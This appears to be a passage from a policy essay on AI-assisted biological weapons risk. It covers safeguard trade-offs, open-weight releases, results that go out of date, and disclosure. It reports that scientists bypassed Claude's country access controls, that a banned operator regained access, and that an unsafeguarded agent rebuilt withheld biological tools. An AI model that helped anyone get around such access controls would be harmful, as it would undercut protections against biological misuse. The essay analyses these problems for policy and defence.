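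MI5 has also set up an AI Threat Assessment Centre, which draws on the AI Security Institute and other agencies. This is sensible because the institute can measure what a model could help people do, and MI5 is better placed to judge whether anyone wants to do it.

Opinion surveys are weaker evidence. Bettelheim and Owens cite an Institute for Security and Technology survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom said that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will do so within two to three years. The specialists who predicted the results of the 2025 laboratory trial overestimated how much the models would help, so a large majority of experts could be wrong about this too.

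### Five cases from actual use

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. The company wrote that evaluations can show what a model is capable of, but not that anyone would use it to develop such weapons. According to Anthropic, no private company had previously published this kind of evidence about its own platform.

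All five cases involved working scientists; three concerned viruses and two concerned toxins. The users had bypassed the controls that block access to Claude from certain countries. Anthropic took the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers doing significant dual-use work regularly evade its access controls. It did not claim that any of the users intended harm, and wrote that the cases were not evidence of an imminent biological threat.

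The last conclusion is well supported, because Anthropic could observe the evasion directly. It is harder to say what the evasion means. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that secrecy can be a sign of a weapons programme, but that the scientists may have wanted the best tools for their work and careers. The pathogens in the cases already cause disease in parts of the world, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. A military connection isn't proof of a weapons programme either, since the US military also funds research on infectious diseases to protect its troops. Koblentz thought it would be a leap to treat the cases as evidence of a secret programme.

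Anthropic chose the five cases as illustrations, so they don't show how common such use is. In a broader search, the company examined 30 days of activity associated with institutions of states it considers adversarial and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science. Some had notable dual-use potential, but Anthropic did not say how many.

The cases also bear on the debate about novices and experts, because most trials have tested whether a chatbot can help a beginner, while the people in Anthropic's report already had training and some apparently had access to laboratories. Claude's help ranged from organising documents to real research assistance. In one case, Anthropic's filters kept the work off its stronger models, and the company judged that the weaker ones had given mainly clerical help with data analysis and planning. These cases do not measure uplift,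 because nobody knows what the same scientists would have achieved without Claude.

### How well safeguards work, and whom they hinder

Anthropic's report shows how far real safeguards fall short of the perfect ones assumed in the worked example. The company's classifiers blocked the kinds of request they were designed to block, but banning accounts worked less well, and one banned operator regained access within days. In other cases the classifiers let most of the work through by design, because they target knowledge that could help novices make known weapons with catastrophic potential, and the research in those cases fell outside that category.

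Anthropic concluded that filters cannot be the only protection, since the same request may come from someone developing a medicine or a weapon and the text often doesn't reveal which. A simple calculation shows how much trouble this causes. Suppose a million people ask a model about biology and ten of them intend harm. A filter that stops nine of the ten and wrongly blocks 1% of everyone else will block

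9 attackers + about 10,000 other people

Fewer than one in a thousand of the people the filter blocks would be attackers. The filter could still be worthwhile if those nine attackers were dangerous enough. But it would also block thousands of students, doctors and researchers. A company or a government can easily overlook the harm to them, because most will give up and do something else, and evaluations of the filter will not record effects such as a delayed vaccine project.

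Anthropic's answer is to combine filters for the most dangerous material with "trusted access" programmes, which reserve some capabilities for people whose identity and institution the company has checked. This should reduce mistaken blocks, and it would keep out most novices, who are unlikely to belong to a suitable institution.

Institutional checks are less certain to stop the users Anthropic described, since several of them apparently worked for real research institutions. The company would have to check that an institution exists and also judge its purposes, which Koblentz's comments suggest is difficult. Such programmes could also exclude good scientists who work independently or in countries that the company doesn't serve. An anonymous expert told Gounder that the five cases were compatible with legitimate researchers trying to get the same help that their American and European colleagues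 get.

Safeguards at one company are also less effective if a comparable model from another company lacks them, because a determined user can switch. This is an argument for common legal requirements, and for regulators to ask how much a safeguard reduces misuse overall instead of how many requests it blocks on one product.

### Rebuilding tools that developers withhold

Some developers of specialised biological AI tools limit access to them by keeping the software closed, giving it only to approved users or publishing only part of the method. The AI Security Institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (October 2026) examines whether such limits still work. The institute and SecureBio built an evaluation of how well AI agents can reproduce a biological tool from limited public information.

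The institute is concerned that if an agent can rebuild a closed tool from what its developers have published, restricting the original may no longer prevent misuse. In SecureBio's tests, a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards reproduced most or all of the reported performance of several published tools, which suggests that the concern is realistic.

Limiting access to a tool could still be useful. Rebuilding it takes time, computing power and some ability to tell whether the result works, and may require data that its developers have not released. These obstacles might delay a well-funded group only briefly, but they could matter a great deal to a novice, at least until agents can handle the rebuilding too. Developers therefore need to consider the paper, the data and the software together, because restricting the software achieves little if the paper contains everything needed to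 recreate it.

The finding also links safeguards on general-purpose agents to the protection of biological tools, which governments usually treat as separate policies. If these agents can rebuild biological tools, a developer who withholds a design tool is relying partly on the safeguards that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic choose for their agents.

### Decisions that nobody can reverse

A company that runs a model on its own computers can add or remove safeguards at any time. If it publishes the model's weights, anyone can copy them, and neither the company nor a government can recall the copies. Users can also run the model without the filters the company would apply on its own computers.

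The earlier example can show what it is worth to be able to change course. Suppose the 20 units of harm would be spread evenly over two years, safeguards cost half a unit a year, and after the first year researchers find out for certain whether the model is dangerous. A company that starts with safeguards and removes them if the model proves safe has an expected cost of

0.5 + 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.6

With an open release, the expected harm is the full 4 units, because the discovery comes too late to help. The open release would be justified only if its additional benefits were worth more than 3.4 units.

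Those benefits can be large. Scientists can study an open model closely, adapt it to unusual problems and use it without sending private data to a company. Open models also help safety researchers such as Li and colleagues, who used them to test whether hazardous knowledge could be removed. An open release also adds little danger if an equally capable model is already public, because anyone who wanted to misuse the new model could have used the old one.

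That last argument is sound for any single release, but it can mislead when developers use it repeatedly. Ten releases, each only slightly more capable than the one before, can add up to a large change. A regulator would do better to compare each new model with a fixed reference point as well as with the latest competitor.

For these reasons, it makes sense to demand stronger evidence of safety before an open release than before a hosted one. The evidence should come from a version without safeguards, since that is what users will be able to run. The EU's AI Act partly reflects this concern. It exempts many openly released models from some of its duties, but not those it classes as posing systemic risk. Soice and colleagues proposed removing the most dangerous publications from the training data. This is one of the few protections that could remain after the weights are public, although users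 might be able to train the model on some of the missing material.

### Results that age

A government also has to consider how long a result will stay valid. By the time the largest laboratory trial published its results, developers had mostly replaced the models it tested, and Rodriguez and colleagues later found that newer models gave more accurate advice on one of the trial's tasks. Official evidence also goes out of date. In October 2026, EconoTimes was still citing the AI Security Institute's findings from December 2025, although companies had released several generations of models since then.

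If a trial shows that a model gives dangerous help, its more capable successors can probably give it too, unless their developers have added better safeguards. But a finding that a model gives no dangerous help may not hold for the next release.

In the worked example, a model that passed the better test had a 2.7% chance of being dangerous. Suppose the developer then releases an update and there is a 3% chance that it turns a safe model into a dangerous one. The total chance of danger becomes

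1 − (0.973 × 0.97) ≈ 5.6%

This is above the 5% at which safeguards become worthwhile, so one modest update would be enough to reverse the decision. Illinois's yearly audits could face the same difficulty, since a developer may release several models between audits.

Governments could give reassuring results an expiry date, or treat them as applying only to the tested model and others that perform similarly on faster tests. The second approach requires confidence that the faster tests predict laboratory results, and there is still little evidence that they do. It would still be better than relying indefinitely on a 2025 result because nobody has paid for a new trial.

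### Whether to publish sensitive findings

Researchers who find that a model gives dangerous help have to decide how much to tell the public. The main argument for openness is that outsiders catch mistakes. Ho and Berg, for example, could criticise Anthropic's fivefold threshold only because the company had published it. Publication also lets other developers check their own models for the same weakness, and it helps voters and legislators judge whether new rules are necessary.

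However, an attacker can learn from a detailed report which model to use, which subjects its filters cover badly and which plans came close to working. Even a finding without technical details might draw attention to an idea that few people had considered. Software researchers face a similar problem and often wait to describe a fault until the developer has fixed it. This can also work for an AI model's safeguards. SecureBio found a fault in GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI corrected it before the public learned of it. But if the finding concerns biology itself, the developer may have nothing to fix.

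AI agents may have made it riskier to publish methods, because an agent could now rebuild a tool from a description that was once useful only to specialists. Researchers who publish a method may therefore be giving more people the means to use it than they expect.

Withholding information also has drawbacks, as the reaction to Anthropic's September report shows. The company said it was withholding the names of institutions, countries and specific agents, although it did name several viruses. It said that identifying the scientists or their laboratories could expose them to harm, which is a good reason when nobody has shown that they did anything wrong. But Koblentz said that judging whether the work belonged to a weapons programme would require knowing the researchers' publications, institutions and funding. Readers therefore cannot confirm or rule out a weapons programme, the most serious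 interpretation of the cases. Governments may be able to, because Anthropic shared some of its findings with them.

Researchers can usually publish the evidence without the dangerous content. They can report how many people took part, what the control group had, how graders marked the work, the highest possible score and the size of the effect, while keeping the questions, answers and transcripts private. A government institute or another trusted reviewer can examine the full version. SB 53 similarly lets developers leave out details to protect public safety or trade secrets, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and explain why, as far as those concerns allow.

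Rules on disclosure also matter because companies that publish voluntarily may release reassuring results and withhold ambiguous ones, which would make the public record look safer than the full evidence warrants. Gounder noted that no law had required Anthropic to publish its report. A legal duty to summarise every assessment would reduce this problem without forcing anyone to publish a model's dangerous answers.

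### Defences that do not depend on a test result

Some policies would be useful even if uplift trials found that language models give attackers little help. On 24 October 2026, the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats earlier and develop vaccines and treatments faster. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) gives the lab no role in testing companies' models and places no duties on developers. Better detection and faster vaccines would help against natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents as well as attacks.

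The government is providing £100 million for the laboratory. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to another £200 million, in forms such as computing power, credits for using their models, access and technical support. Up to two-thirds of the laboratory's resources would therefore come from two suppliers, and the total depends partly on how they value their own services. This conflict of interest is less serious than it would be if the laboratory had to judge those companies' products.

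Screening orders for synthetic DNA is another example. It happens later, when someone needs materials, so it can stop a person whichever model they used, and even if they used none. In October 2024, Britain issued voluntary guidance that recommends screening both customers and orders. The government has said it could make the guidance mandatory.
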